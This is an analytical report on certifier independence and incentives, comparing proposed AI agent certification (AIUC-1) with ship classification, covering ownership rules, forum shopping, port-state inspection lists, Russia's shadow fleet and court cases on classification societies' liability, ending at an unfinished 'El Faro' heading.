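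The strength of that reason depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. According to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*, AIUC says its policies cover up to $50 million in losses and are backed by other insurers. If a certified agent caused a $50 million loss and AIUC carried 10% of it, AIUC would pay $5 million and the other insurers would pay $45 million. Those insurers would then have the stronger reason to check AIUC's work, and could refuse to back more policies if they found it poor.

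Insurance also gives AIUC little reason to catch harm that seldom leads to claims, such as an agent that quietly treats some customers worse than others.

Selling AIUC to an AI developer would undermine the independence that Kvist is offering customers. As he told Goldman, "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing". But venture investors eventually need to sell their shares, usually through a stock-market listing or a sale of the whole company. Emergence's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company* describes AIUC as a potential "adoption layer for AI agents", a position that would make it very valuable to agent developers.

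### A hypothetical sale to an AI developer

Suppose that most large companies insist on AIUC-1, and that a developer that sells its own AI agents then buys AIUC.

The developer would immediately own its competitors' test results. Contracts might forbid AIUC from sharing them, but a competitor would struggle to prove a breach. The developer could learn which attacks worked against other agents and tell its salespeople to focus on those weaknesses.

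A developer that owned the certifier could put competitors at a disadvantage without issuing a false certificate. It could use the next revision of the standard to add requirements that its own agents already met. A rule that every agent must keep a particular kind of log, for example, might sound reasonable but take competitors months to implement. The developer could also test competitors' agents more slowly than its own, or withdraw approval from an auditor who had been hard on it.

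The earlier formula shows why an owner with other interests is more dangerous. An independent certifier weighs only the fees at stake, *F*, against the expected loss from exposure, *p* × *L*. A developer that owns a certifier also has *G*, its gain outside the certification business, such as sales that its agents win from competitors. Bias pays when

*F* + *G* > *p* × *L*

In the earlier example with a 15% chance of exposure, an independent certifier stayed honest because its expected loss of $15 million exceeded the $10 million in fees. If a developer owned the certifier and would also gain $20 million in sales of its agents, the total benefit of bias would be $30 million, more than the expected loss. But exposure might also damage the developer's own reputation. If exposure would cost it $300 million altogether, the expected loss would be $45 million, and honesty would again be the better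 choice.

A developer that owned AIUC might run it fairly if it wanted companies to trust AI agents in general. Competitors would still have reason to suspect it, and some would look for another certificate. But if their customers' contracts required AIUC-1, they might not be able to switch quickly and might have to keep paying a rival for the certificate they needed to make sales.

### Reviewing the sale

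A rule could prohibit any change in control of a certifier without an authority's approval. The authority would ask whether the buyer sells products that the certifier assesses, who would see the client files and who would control the standard. It could block the sale or attach conditions, such as requiring a buyer that develops AI to place its competitors' files with an independent firm.

Ordinary merger control does not protect a certifier's independence. It tests whether a deal will reduce competition, so a developer might be allowed to buy its only certifier if the two companies do not compete. Authorities can object that the developer could shut out its competitors, but they would need evidence about a young market. In the United States, the sale of a very small assessor might also be too small for the companies to have to notify authorities.

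California could include ownership in its criteria for designating independent verification organisations, and suspend an organisation after a sale until officials had examined the new owner. That would protect people who relied on the state's designation, but AIUC's owners could still sell a private scheme that needed no designation.

Contracts could partly fill this gap. The AICPA, which offers a joint certification with AIUC, could reserve the right to end it if AIUC changed hands. Large customers could agree to accept AIUC-1 only while no seller of AI agents controlled AIUC. Both would need to insist on these terms before the certificate became indispensable, because they would have much less bargaining power afterwards.

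### Capping ownership

An ownership cap is simpler than a review because everybody knows the limit in advance. A rule modelled on the FCC's could bar any AI developer from owning 10% or more of a certifier that assesses its products, which would prevent the hypothetical sale.

A cap on stakes in the certifier would work less well against smaller holdings. Suppose an investor owns 5% of a certifier and 10% of an AI company. A lenient certificate would raise the AI company's value by $200 million but, once exposed, cost the certifier $100 million. The investor would gain $20 million on one holding and lose $5 million on the other, so it would prefer leniency even though its stake in the certifier was well below the cap. A 5% holder may have little influence, but several investors with similar holdings could have a lot.

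Intertek's new ownership shows how stakes can add up. EQT's *Update on Equity Co-Investors* puts the combined indirect share of EQT's partners at about 25.9%. The partners include Mubadala and Luxinva, which invest for Abu Dhabi, and Canadian and Dutch pension investors, whose shares of 4.5% and 3.1% would each fall below the FCC's 5% reporting threshold. There is no sign that these investors want to influence certificates, but a cap applied to each holder separately could miss a group of holders who did.

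A strict cap also excludes useful money. Most technology investors own shares in AI companies, and the cap would exclude more investors once large developers are listed and pension funds hold their shares. A rule could instead count only holdings large enough to matter in both the certifier and the AI company. It could also ban certifiers from giving board seats or client files to investors in their clients. These measures would be harder to enforce than a single percentage, but they would address influence more directly.

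### Placing the standard with a non-profit

AIUC could transfer its standard, its mark and the approval of auditors to an independent non-profit, and keep the testing and insurance businesses. A buyer could then acquire AIUC without gaining power over the rules. If the non-profit also licensed other companies to issue the certificate, a seller that distrusted AIUC's new owner could get it from one of them. The client files would still pass to the buyer, so this remedy would also need strict confidentiality rules.

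TRUSTe's history shows that non-profit status does not guarantee diligence and may not last. A founding document can make conversion to a for-profit harder by requiring a court or public authority to approve any sale of the standard. The non-profit would also need income from sources other than AIUC, because it would have trouble refusing AIUC's requests if it depended on AIUC's licence fees. Holding AIUC shares would put it in much the same position as UL Standards & Engagement.

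In shipping, a foundation owns DNV, and a charity owns Lloyd's Register, the British classification society. Non-profit owners like these don't have to satisfy outside shareholders, but they can still sell parts of the business. In 2021 Lloyd's Register sold its management-system certification and inspection arm to funds run by Goldman Sachs, leaving clients who had chosen a charity-owned certifier with one owned by private equity.

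AIUC's investors would probably resist giving up the standard, because much of the company's potential value comes from controlling it. They would lose least by giving it up now, while customers can still choose not to ask for AIUC-1. An early transfer might even help the certificate spread, since cautious customers would know that no future owner of AIUC could rewrite the rules.

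## Choosing the most lenient flag, certifier or jurisdiction

Rules on payment and ownership achieve little if a seller can take its product to a certifier or country where those rules do not apply. Forum shopping means choosing the flag, certifier or jurisdiction expected to give the most favourable answer. The term comes from litigation, where a plaintiff with a choice of courts picks the one most likely to rule in its favour.

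Sellers may have a choice of law, of assessor and of standard:

| Choice | Shipowner | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Flag state | Countries or states where it sells or seeks legal credit for an assessment |
| Assessor | Classification society | Notified body, ISO certifier or independent verification organisation |
| Standard | Mostly comes with the classification society, which writes its own rules | ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 or a European standard |

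Many changes of certifier have innocent reasons. A shipowner may want a cheaper survey, a surveyor in the next port or a classification society that knows gas carriers. Outsiders can see that an owner switched but not why, so they have to infer the motive from which ships switch. If owners wanted only a lower price or faster service, ships in poor condition should change certifier no more often than sound ones.

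Shopping also affects how those being chosen behave. Reilly and Klerman (2016) argue in *Forum Selling* that some judges want more cases, for prestige or local benefits, and so have an incentive to bend the law towards plaintiffs, who choose the court. A flag register that depends on fees has a more direct incentive to please shipowners.

### When a seller prefers a strict certifier

Sellers sometimes prefer a tougher certifier to the most lenient one. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) models this choice as a three-stage game. The owner of a product or idea picks a certifier. The certifier studies it and decides whether to endorse it, and may demand changes such as a lower price. Users then decide whether to adopt it. Certifiers differ in how much they care about the owner's interests relative to the quality users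 receive. A tougher certifier is less likely to give its endorsement, but that endorsement persuades more users or lets the owner charge more.

Suppose a company sells an AI agent to customers who will buy it only if they think it is at least 75% likely to be sound. Nobody knows beforehand whether the agent is sound. Two certifiers each pass every sound agent, but the lenient one also passes 60% of unsound agents, while the strict one passes only 10%.

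| Buyers' belief that the agent is sound | Certifier | Chance of a pass | Buyers' belief after a pass | Chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Lenient | 80% | 62.5% | 0% |
| 50% | Strict | 55% | 91% | 55% |
| 70% | Lenient | 88% | 80% | 88% |
| 70% | Strict | 73% | 96% | 73% |

In the top row, 50 of every 100 agents are sound. The lenient certifier passes those 50 and 30 of the unsound ones, so only 50 of its 80 certificates go to sound agents. That is too few to convince these buyers, so the company needs the strict certifier. When buyers initially think an agent has a 70% chance of being sound, the lenient certificate is just convincing enough, and the company prefers it because it is easier to get. This matches Lerner and Tirole's result that sellers with more attractive offerings choose friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions to users.

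A company can also win over doubtful buyers with a concession instead of a stricter certificate. Suppose these buyers would accept the lenient certificate if the price fell from $100 to $75. The company would then expect to earn $60 with the lenient certifier (80% of $75) and $55 with the strict one, so it would choose the lenient certifier and lower its price.

All this assumes that buyers know which certifier is strict. If they bought any certified product regardless of who certified it, the lenient certifier would win in both cases, by 80% to 55% and by 88% to 73%. A certifier can also lose buyers' trust altogether by siding with sellers. *Certifying New Technologies* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) shows that in a simple one-period setting, a standards body certifies effectively only if it gives users' interests enough weight.

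Sellers can shop for a lenient certifier more easily when failed applications are kept secret. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) models sellers who apply to a lower-ranked certifier after a higher-ranked one rejects them. Certifiers may keep rejections secret partly because sellers want to avoid the stigma. Secrecy can also increase a top certifier's market power, since buyers who see a lower-tier certificate will suspect that a better certifier rejected the seller.

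Lerner and Tirole are sceptical of regulating the choice of certifier. In their model, regulation cannot improve on private choices for mildly attractive standards, and partial regulation makes society worse off for attractive ones. But the model includes only owners, certifiers and users. It leaves out third parties, such as a fishing village beside a tanker route or a job applicant whom a certified system rejects. Where the harm falls mainly on such people, buyers' willingness to pay is a poor guide to how strict the certifier should be.

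### Flag-hopping and class-hopping

Port inspectors record the condition of ships whose flags and classification societies are public, so shipping offers a direct test of whether owners of ships in poor condition switch flag or society more often. Port authorities consider both when deciding which ships to inspect, so owners might switch to avoid future inspections. Cariou and Wolff (2011) examined whether they do in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, using six years of inspections covering 7,500 vessels.

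They used bivariate probit models, which estimate the chances of two yes-or-no events together. In general form, each ship has one score for changing flag and another for changing class:

flag score = *b*₁ × (ship's characteristics) + *e*₁

class score = *b*₂ × (ship's characteristics) + *e*₂

A change occurs when the score is above zero. The terms *e*₁ and *e*₂ stand for influences missing from the data, and they can be correlated in this model, unlike in two separate models. For example, an owner short of money might look for a cheaper flag and a cheaper classification society at the same time.

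Vessels in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag and class, as were vessels that had changed them before. The second result suggests that some owners switch habitually, though it could also mean that each change puts a ship under a register or classification society that its owner soon has reason to leave.

Forum shopping would produce this pattern, but so could other causes. A classification society may have expelled a rusty ship whose owner wanted to stay, or someone may have bought a bad ship and moved it to the flag used for the rest of their fleet. The finding also shows only which ships switch, not whether their new certifiers were more lenient than the old ones.

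*Evidence on target factors used for port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2009) examined 26,515 inspections in the Indian Ocean region from 2002 to 2006. The ship's age contributed 40% to explaining detentions, its classification society (as recognised organisation) 31% and the place of inspection 17%. A ship's classification society was therefore a strong predictor of whether inspectors would detain it. This could be because some societies were lenient, or because careful societies happened to attract neglected ships.

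### Performance lists and targeted inspections

Port states cannot stop an owner from changing flag, but they can make a bad flag less attractive by inspecting, detaining and banning ships. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), an agreement among the maritime authorities of Canada and most European coastal countries, publishes rankings of flags and recognised organisations. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 inspections and 688 detentions in 2025, a detention rate of 4.18%, up from 4.03% the year before. Members also banned ships from their ports 19 times.

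The flag lists use three years of inspections and an allowable detention rate of 7%. For a flag with *N* inspections, with *p* = 0.07, the limits are

*Np* ± [0.5 + 1.645 × √(*Np*(1 − *p*))]

The part in square brackets allows for chance. A flag with more detentions than the upper limit goes on the Black List, one with fewer than the lower limit goes on the White List, and the rest go on the Grey List. Panama's ships were inspected 5,731 times, so *Np* is about 401 and the limits are 433 and 369. Panama had 338 detentions, so it is on the White List.

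| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Russia | 83 | 5 | 6.0% | Grey |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

A flag can qualify for the White List with a detention rate well above the average, as Panama does, because the yardstick is 7%. Russia's rate is almost the same as Panama's, but it has had only 83 inspections, too few for the formula to rule out chance. Hansa's *Paris MoU sees an increase in the number of ships detained* counts 40 flags on the White List, 19 on the Grey and ten on the Black.

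Recognised organisations face a stricter yardstick of 2%, which counts only detentions for defects they were responsible for. DNV had 26 such detentions in 18,350 inspections, while the Bulgarian register had 11 in 273 and was in the low-performing group. The Russian Maritime Register of Shipping, which IACS expelled in 2022, had none in 146 and is in the top group. That record reflects well on its work on ships that still call at European and Canadian ports, but it is little evidence about the tankers that carry Russian oil to Asia.

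Each ship's risk profile depends on these lists, its age and type, its operating company's record and its own inspections over the past 36 months. According to *Port state control inspections in the European Union* (Graziano, Cariou and colleagues, 2017), a high-risk ship must be inspected again once six months have passed since its last inspection, a standard-risk ship after 12 months and a low-risk ship after 36. This gives the owner of a bad ship a reason to leave a Black List flag for a White List one, which is the motive Cariou and Wolff suspected. But the ship keeps its own inspection record when it changes flag, so the owner can improve only part of its risk profile.

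A ship's flag status helps predict whether inspectors will detain it. In the 32,206 inspections from 2014 and 2015 that Graziano and colleagues studied, inspectors detained 2.7% of White List ships, 8.8% of Grey List ships and between 12.1% and 15.7% of ships in the two Black List groups reported. Some of the difference may be because inspectors look harder at ships they already distrust.

Graziano and colleagues found that inspectors in different EU countries also differed significantly in how often they reported a defect or detained a ship, after adjusting for the kinds of ship each country received. They warn of "port-shopping", in which operators favour ports with less stringent enforcement. In the Indian Ocean, Cariou and colleagues found that differences between countries came mostly from the ships that called at their ports. Both results could be true if strict regions push their worst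 ships elsewhere. Sabine Knapp, who researches ship inspections, told TradeWinds that some of the highest-risk shipping ends up in the Indian Ocean because Europe and the United States force it out.

Private companies can use the same information. The *Shipping Industry Flag State Performance Table* (2026) combines the Paris lists with those of the equivalent Tokyo agreement and the US Coast Guard. But *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that most financial institutions do not include port inspection results in their compliance checks. It recommends that the EU and Britain publish an official list of high-risk registers that banks and insurers could act on.

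### False flags and the return to Russia's register

The lists have little effect on ships that avoid the ports that use them. Russia's "shadow fleet" of ageing tankers with obscure owners carries sanctioned oil outside Western insurance and oversight. Many of these tankers pass through European waters without calling at a port, so they escape routine inspection.

One tanker shows how far an owner can go to find a flag. *Your Papers, Please* (Kravets, 2026) lists nine names for a ship now called Phoenix, including Kiwala, Pushpa and Boracay. It has flown the flags of Hong Kong, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, St Kitts and Nevis, landlocked Mongolia, Gabon and Djibouti. It also flew the flag of Benin, where it was never registered. Estonia detained it, French commandos boarded it, and by January 2026 it was under the Russian flag.

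The Benin flag was false, meaning that the ship claimed a registration Benin had not granted. No authority is responsible for such a ship, so its owner has gone further than picking a lenient one. *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the IMO had identified 587 such ships by late November, up from 529 in April. Fraudsters set up websites that imitate real registers, and they forge the registers' documents. Some ships claim the flag of a country that has no international register.

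Ships turned to false flags largely because real ones became harder to get. Under pressure from Western governments, Barbados and Palau removed all the sanctioned shadow tankers from their registers, and Panama cut its number by almost two-thirds, according to *Russian flag refuge* (2026), a briefing by CREA, a research group that tracks Russian fuel exports. The EU and Britain also sanctioned the company that runs the Comoros register. But a false flag leaves a ship stateless, and the law of the sea lets warships board ships they reasonably suspect of having no nationality. On 1 December 2026 an EU naval force boarded the tanker Soufia 1 in the Arabian Sea on that ground and confirmed it was stateless.

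Russia's own flag removes that ground for boarding. CREA counts 107 vessels that joined the Russian register between January 2025 and June 2026. Of these, 87% were already under sanctions and 56% had flown at least one false flag since being sanctioned. Monthly arrivals peaked at 25 in December 2025 and fell to three in June 2026. RUSI took the slowdown in early 2026 as a possible sign that Russia did not want responsibility for so many old ships. But FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026) cites Lloyd's List Intelligence data showing that 86 ships switched to the Russian flag between the start of July and early October, the fastest pace so far. By September, Russian-flagged ships carried 36% of the oil the shadow fleet delivered, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Now Sails Under Its Own Flag* (2026).

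CREA's count of false flags fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 in June 2026, while the IMO's rose. The IMO counts ships in any trade, but CREA counts only shadow vessels, so false flagging could have spread among other ships even as Russia's tankers abandoned it.

These moves are weaker evidence that owners sought lax safety rules than they first appear. The owners mainly needed a flag that would tolerate sanctioned cargo, and later one that would deter boarding. Lloyd's List points out that registers such as Panama's have acted against ships in illicit trades, so some owners did not choose to leave their old flag.

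Safety can still suffer, because a Russian-flagged tanker can also get its classification and insurance in Russia, which leaves few outsiders with a reason or a right to inspect it. In March 2026 the Russian-flagged gas carrier Arctic Metagaz exploded in the Mediterranean and drifted for more than a month with 60,000 tonnes of liquefied gas aboard. CREA says Russia mounted no salvage operation and left Libya, Malta and Italy to deal with the ship.

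### Shopping among AI regimes

An AI company has less freedom than a shipowner to choose which law applies to it. A ship is subject to its flag state's law wherever it sails, but the EU's AI Act applies to systems sold in the EU wherever the seller is based. The company can still choose among assessors and approving authorities, and above all it can influence what they assess.

The AI Act lets providers choose among notified bodies, but a provider must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another one, and a notified body must tell the others about certificates it refuses. A refused company can still apply elsewhere, but the next assessor should know about the refusal. If a company withdraws because it expects a refusal, other notified bodies might not find out. The EU's medical-device rules address this by requiring notified bodies to report withdrawn applications as well.

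There is no record of how AI companies behave under the duties for high-risk systems, because those duties have not yet taken effect. A company may apply to a second notified body for reasons other than leniency. The first may have refused the application only because it could not assess that type of product, as often happened with medical devices.

**American states.** A developer cannot decide where an injured customer will sue, but it may be able to choose which state's approved assessor to hire and then show the result to customers everywhere. Ohio's bill would give developers the most room to find a lenient assessor, because it would let each assessor choose the risks it examines. One assessor could specialise in cyberattacks and another in bias, and a developer could hire whichever examined the risks it handled best. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the bill requires methods rigorous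 enough for the chosen risks, and Ohio could revoke a licence if those methods became obsolete. Neither safeguard would require an assessor to examine a risk it had left out.

A state could attract assessors' offices by approving assessors leniently, much as some judges, according to Reilly and Klerman, attract plaintiffs by favoring them. This is a prediction, because the state schemes are too new to show whether it happens.

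Certifiers can also look for a lenient accreditor. Mutual recognition makes this tempting, because a certifier loses nothing by applying to the least demanding accreditor if buyers must treat them all as equal. Accreditors review one another to prevent this, but whether that works depends on their willingness to criticise a fellow member. BSI's three accreditations do not suggest that it sought leniency, since it still had to meet the requirements of the first after gaining the others.

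A company can choose which risks are assessed without changing certifier, and this is the best-documented kind of choice in AI. Kalkar and colleagues report that frontier developers largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 likewise let the company choose what to submit. Suppose a company sells one model both for drafting emails and for screening job applicants. It could have only the email product assessed, which carries little risk, and display the result on a website that sells both.

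Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to the version, uses and operating conditions the assessor examined, and would require the assessor to justify any departure from its original plan. A company could still choose an easy question for the assessment, but buyers could see that it had done so.

Nobody appears to have shown that AI companies with worse products switch assessors more often. A study like Cariou and Wolff's would need data on which assessors each company had approached, which had turned it down and how its products later performed. Shipping has such data because port inspectors examine ships regardless of who certified them and publish their findings.

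### Do large markets pull standards up?

Some scholars expect strict rules to spread, rather than a race to the bottom. When a market is too valuable to abandon and making a separate product for it costs too much, companies follow that market's rules everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the "Brussels effect".

Evidence from shipping supports this view. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands run open registers, which accept ships from foreign owners and have a reputation for light regulation, but all three are on the Paris MoU's White List. Owners want to trade with Europe, so a register that lets its ships deteriorate becomes less useful to them. Panama has also expelled sanctioned tankers, giving up their fees.

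Europe's lists have little effect on the shadow fleet, because its owners sell oil to buyers in Asia and can do without European ports. A strict market's influence depends on whether sellers need access to it, and most large AI developers do need American and European customers. Training a frontier model is also so expensive that few companies would build a separate one for each region, which favours a single high standard for the model itself.

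Safeguards added after training are cheaper to vary between markets than the model itself. A developer could keep strict filters and human review for European customers and switch them off elsewhere, or sell a feature everywhere except Europe. An assessment of the European version would then be a poor guide for a buyer in Kenya or Peru, even though both versions ran on the same model.

A large market can also lower standards. If the biggest buyers accept a lenient certificate, most sellers will get that one, and few may bother to supply a small country that requires a stricter one.

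## Liability of ship classification societies after disasters

The people harmed by a lenient certifier often had no say in choosing it. Passengers, cargo owners and coastal towns can sue a classification society after a ship it certified sinks, and leniency would become expensive if they usually won. For a long time they lost, and in 1995 a British judge, Lord Steyn, noted that no English court had ever made a classification society pay cargo owners for a careless survey. In September 2026, however, an Italian court ordered a society to pay more than €60 million over a ferry disaster.

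A shipowner can sue its classification society for breach of contract. A flag state that has had to compensate victims can try to recover the money from the recognised organisation it authorised. Everyone else has to rely on tort law, which doesn't require a contract between the parties.

Outsiders who sue a classification society after a disaster must first show that it owed them a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm them. Without one, a court will reject their claim however careless the surveyor was. The society may also argue that it was acting for the flag state and so shares that state's sovereign immunity, which protects a state from lawsuits in another country's courts. Limitation of liability caps the damages shipowners must pay but generally doesn't cover classification societies, which makes some judges reluctant to hold the societies liable at all.

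### What a shipowner can recover

The cruise ship Sundancer struck a rock off western Canada in 1984 and sank. Its owner sued ABS, the American classification society, for $264 million, arguing that ABS should have noticed defects that let the flooding spread. ABS had charged $85,000 for its work. In *Sundance Cruises v. American Bureau of Shipping* (1993), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, saw the gap between the two sums as strong evidence that the parties never meant ABS to carry such a risk. The court said the owner was responsible for its own ship and could not treat the class certificate as a guarantee that the ship was sound.

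ABS had also issued safety certificates on behalf of the Bahamas, the ship's flag state, and the court held that ABS was immune from claims over those certificates. *Public Function Liability of Classification Societies* (Ulfbeck and Møllmann, 2019) traces this immunity to a Bahamian law that protects government appointees who issue certificates in good faith.

The argument about fees is reasonable between two companies that could have negotiated a different contract. It is much weaker when applied to a drowned passenger's family, who never agreed to give up their claims in return for a cheap survey.

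### The Nicholas H

In February 1986 the bulk carrier Nicholas H was carrying lead and zinc from South America to Europe when its hull cracked. The ship anchored off Puerto Rico, where a surveyor for the Japanese classification society Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK) recommended permanent repairs in dry dock. The owner objected, because the crew would have had to unload the cargo first. The surveyor then changed his mind and let the ship continue with temporary repairs. The new welds cracked the day after it sailed, and the ship sank within a week, with no deaths.

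The cargo was worth more than $6 million. The shipowner paid about $500,000, the legal limit for a ship of that size, and the cargo owners sued NKK for the remaining $5.7 million. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided the case in *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995). The judges assumed that the surveyor had been careless and had caused the loss, so they could decide whether NKK owed the cargo owners a duty of care.

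English law asks whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the two sides had a close enough relationship, and whether a duty would be "fair, just and reasonable". By four votes to one, the judges decided that a duty would fail the last test. Lord Steyn gave three main reasons:

- International rules already divided cargo losses between shipowners and cargo owners, and both sides bought insurance on that basis. NKK would pass its new costs on to shipowners, who would lose part of the benefit of their limit.
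- NKK was a non-profit body doing work that states would otherwise have to do. Fear of lawsuits might make it defensive, and it might refuse to survey the ships that most needed it.
- The duty would be hard to confine to emergencies. NKK carried out about 14,500 surveys a year, and any of them could lead to a claim.

Lord Lloyd, who dissented, pointed out that a repairer who carelessly left the ship unsafe would be liable for the cargo without any cap. He could not see why a surveyor who gave the repairer bad advice should escape liability. He added that patients can sue hospitals, which are often charities too. He also noted that the court had no evidence about the cost of insurance, and that competition might stop societies from passing that cost on to shipowners.

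Lord Lloyd was more persuasive on insurance, since the majority relied on untested predictions. Lord Steyn's first reason is stronger than the majority's insurance argument, but it depends on the claimants being businesses that had insured their goods under known rules. It has little bearing on people who are killed or injured. Lord Lloyd thought it almost self-evident that the surveyor owed a duty to the crew, and NKK's own barrister was inclined to agree. De Bruyne also cites *Perrett v Collins* (1998), in which an English court rejected similar policy arguments from a private body that certified light aircraft.

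The judges agreed that NKK in practice controlled whether the ship sailed. Lord Steyn wrote that owners were under "irresistible commercial pressure" to keep their ships in class. The court therefore recognised that a classification society could have a regulator's power over a ship without having to pay for cargo lost through its mistakes.

The Dutch supreme court reached a similar result in 2004, after a barge called the Linda capsized while loading and damaged a dredging installation. A classification society had certified the barge a year earlier despite its corroded bottom plating. The court ruled that the inspection rules existed to promote safety on the water and did not protect the installation's owner against this kind of loss.

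### Two oil spills

The tanker Erika broke up off Brittany in December 1999, and its oil polluted the French coast. RINA, the Italian classification society, had renewed the ship's class certificate the month before. French prosecutors brought criminal charges, and public bodies and associations affected by the spill claimed damages in the same trial. In September 2012 France's highest criminal court, part of the Cour de cassation, upheld RINA's conviction and a fine of €175,000. It also held RINA jointly liable, with the oil company Total and two men responsible for the ship, for about €200 million in damages.

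An international treaty that directs most claims for tanker spills to the shipowner might have protected RINA. The French court held that RINA could not rely on it because its conduct had been reckless, meaning it had taken a serious risk that it should have known would probably cause damage. The damages were more than a thousand times the fine, so the civil claims were a far greater financial threat than the criminal penalty.

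The tanker Prestige, which the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) had classed, broke up off Galicia in November 2002 and spilled 64,000 tonnes of oil. Spain sued ABS in New York, accusing it of recklessly certifying a ship that was unfit to carry oil. In 2010 the trial judge ruled that ABS owed no duty to a coastal state in these circumstances. In August 2012 the Second Circuit upheld the result for a narrower reason. It assumed that ABS might have a duty not to be reckless, but found that Spain had too little evidence of recklessness to justify a trial.

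Within a month of each other, a French court made one classification society help pay for a spill and an American court did not hold another liable. The Prestige ruling did not establish that classification societies can never be liable to coastal states. Even if Spain had proved recklessness, it would have had to explain its own role in the disaster. According to De Bruyne, Spanish and Portuguese authorities had refused the leaking tanker a sheltered harbour, and tugs took it out into the Atlantic, where rough seas broke it up.

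### Does a certifier share the flag state's immunity?

Most courts now give foreign states immunity only for sovereign acts, such as making laws, and not for commercial ones, such as buying supplies. Ship certification is difficult to classify because a private company does the work for a fee, but the ship cannot legally trade without the result. Judges have disagreed for decades:

| Case and court | Year | Could the society claim immunity? |
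|---|---|---|
| Sundancer, US Second Circuit | 1993 | Yes for the flag state's certificates, no for class |
| Erika, Paris trial court | 2008 | No for class; left open for the flag state's certificates |
| Erika, Paris appeal court | 2010 | Yes in principle, but RINA had given it up by taking part in the trial |
| Al Salam Boccaccio 98, Genoa trial court | 2012 | Yes, for both kinds of work |
| Al Salam Boccaccio 98, EU Court of Justice | 2020 | No, unless the society used public powers |
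| Al Salam Boccaccio 98, Italian Corte di cassazione | 2020 | No |

The Panamanian-flagged ferry Al Salam Boccaccio 98 sank in the Red Sea in February 2006, killing more than 1,000 people. RINA had classed the ship and certified it for Panama. Victims' relatives sued RINA in Genoa, where it is headquartered, and RINA argued that it shared Panama's immunity.

RINA had a serious argument because the SOLAS convention requires other countries to treat a recognised organisation's certificate as if the flag state had issued it. The IMO's model agreement for delegating this work also gave the organisation the same legal defences as the state. The Genoa court accepted RINA's claim in 2012 and saw no point in separating class certificates from the flag state's certificates, since a ship needs both.

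The Genoa court later asked the EU's Court of Justice for guidance. In *LG and Others v Rina SpA* (2020), the court held that acting for a state, or for a public purpose, does not by itself confer immunity. Immunity depended on whether RINA had used powers that private parties lack. RINA had worked for pay under a commercial contract with the shipowner. Panama had kept control over the choice and interpretation of the technical requirements, and RINA only checked whether the ship met them. Any ban on sailing after a ship lost its certificate came from the law rather than from RINA.

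The EU court left the final check on these facts to the Genoa court. In December 2020 Italy's highest court, the Corte di cassazione, rejected RINA's claim to immunity outright. According to its *Sentenza delle Sezioni unite civili sul tragico naufragio* (2022), only acts of government in a narrow sense qualify for immunity, and the victims' right of access to a court also weighed against it.

These rulings removed an immunity defence that would have been especially unfair to foreign victims. The ferry carried Egyptian passengers between Saudi Arabia and Egypt under a Panamanian certificate, and if RINA had been immune in Italy, their families would have had to pursue it in Panama. But the EU court's reasoning depends partly on the certifier having little discretion. If a government let a private AI assessor decide which risks mattered and how much risk was acceptable, the assessor would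 have a better argument that it was exercising public power and was therefore immune.

### The Genoa judgment of 2026

Once immunity no longer prevented it, the Genoa court could examine what RINA had done. inforMARE's *Naufragio dell'Al Salam Boccaccio '98, RINA responsabile secondo il tribunale di Genova* (2026) summarises the judgment, which the court filed on 17 September.

A fire broke out in a trailer on the ferry's garage deck. The water the crew sprayed on it did not drain properly, and the ship began to lean to starboard. To straighten it, the captain filled ballast tanks on the port side. Air vents on most ships discharge any overflow from these tanks into the sea, but this ferry's vents emptied into the garage. The overflow added to the flooding, and the ship capsized.

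The court blamed RINA for failing to make sure the crew knew about the vents. The ship's technical documents did not adequately highlight them, and the officers' emergency manual lacked essential instructions on what to do when the ship leaned. All the documents were in Italian, which the Egyptian crew could not read. International rules forbid issuing a safety-management certificate unless the crew has information in a language it understands. The judge listed 22 other kinds of negligence, including poor checks on safety drills.

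RINA argued that the captain's decision was so unusual that it broke the causal link between RINA's conduct and the sinking. The judge replied that RINA's omissions had led to the captain's error and that its negligence was the main cause of the disaster.

The court's own experts had reached a more cautious conclusion. In their report, quoted in *Negligence by Rina* (Preve, 2026), they wrote that better checks would most likely have led to a better-run ship, but that it was "impossible to prove that the accident would not have occurred". The two conclusions are compatible, because a civil court needs only to find a cause more likely than not. Still, the judge had to infer what the captain would have done if he had known about the vents, and the captain was lost in the sinking.

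The court ordered RINA to pay more than €60 million to about 700 relatives. Puente de Mando's *RINA Ordered to Pay Over €60 Million for 1,071 Deaths* (2026) reports that those who had received nothing before got between €100,000 and €150,000 each, about ten times the amounts set in Egypt. The families' lawyers had asked for €300 million. Some women had already received compensation from the shipowner under inheritance rules that gave them half a man's share, and the court ordered RINA to pay them the difference.

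RINA says it profoundly disagrees with the judgment. It points out that two technical inquiries, including the flag state's, and several criminal and administrative proceedings attributed the sinking to the shipowner and captain. This is a first-instance ruling, so a higher court could overturn it. In late November, *Disastro traghetto Boccaccio, non risarcite 1.097 vittime* (Moizo and Sansa, 2026) reported that RINA had not paid.

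The delay also makes the judgment a weaker deterrent to other certifiers. At the 7% discount rate used earlier for the cost of exposure, a €60 million bill due in 20 years is equivalent to about €15.5 million today, unless the court adds enough interest to offset the delay.

### The El Faro

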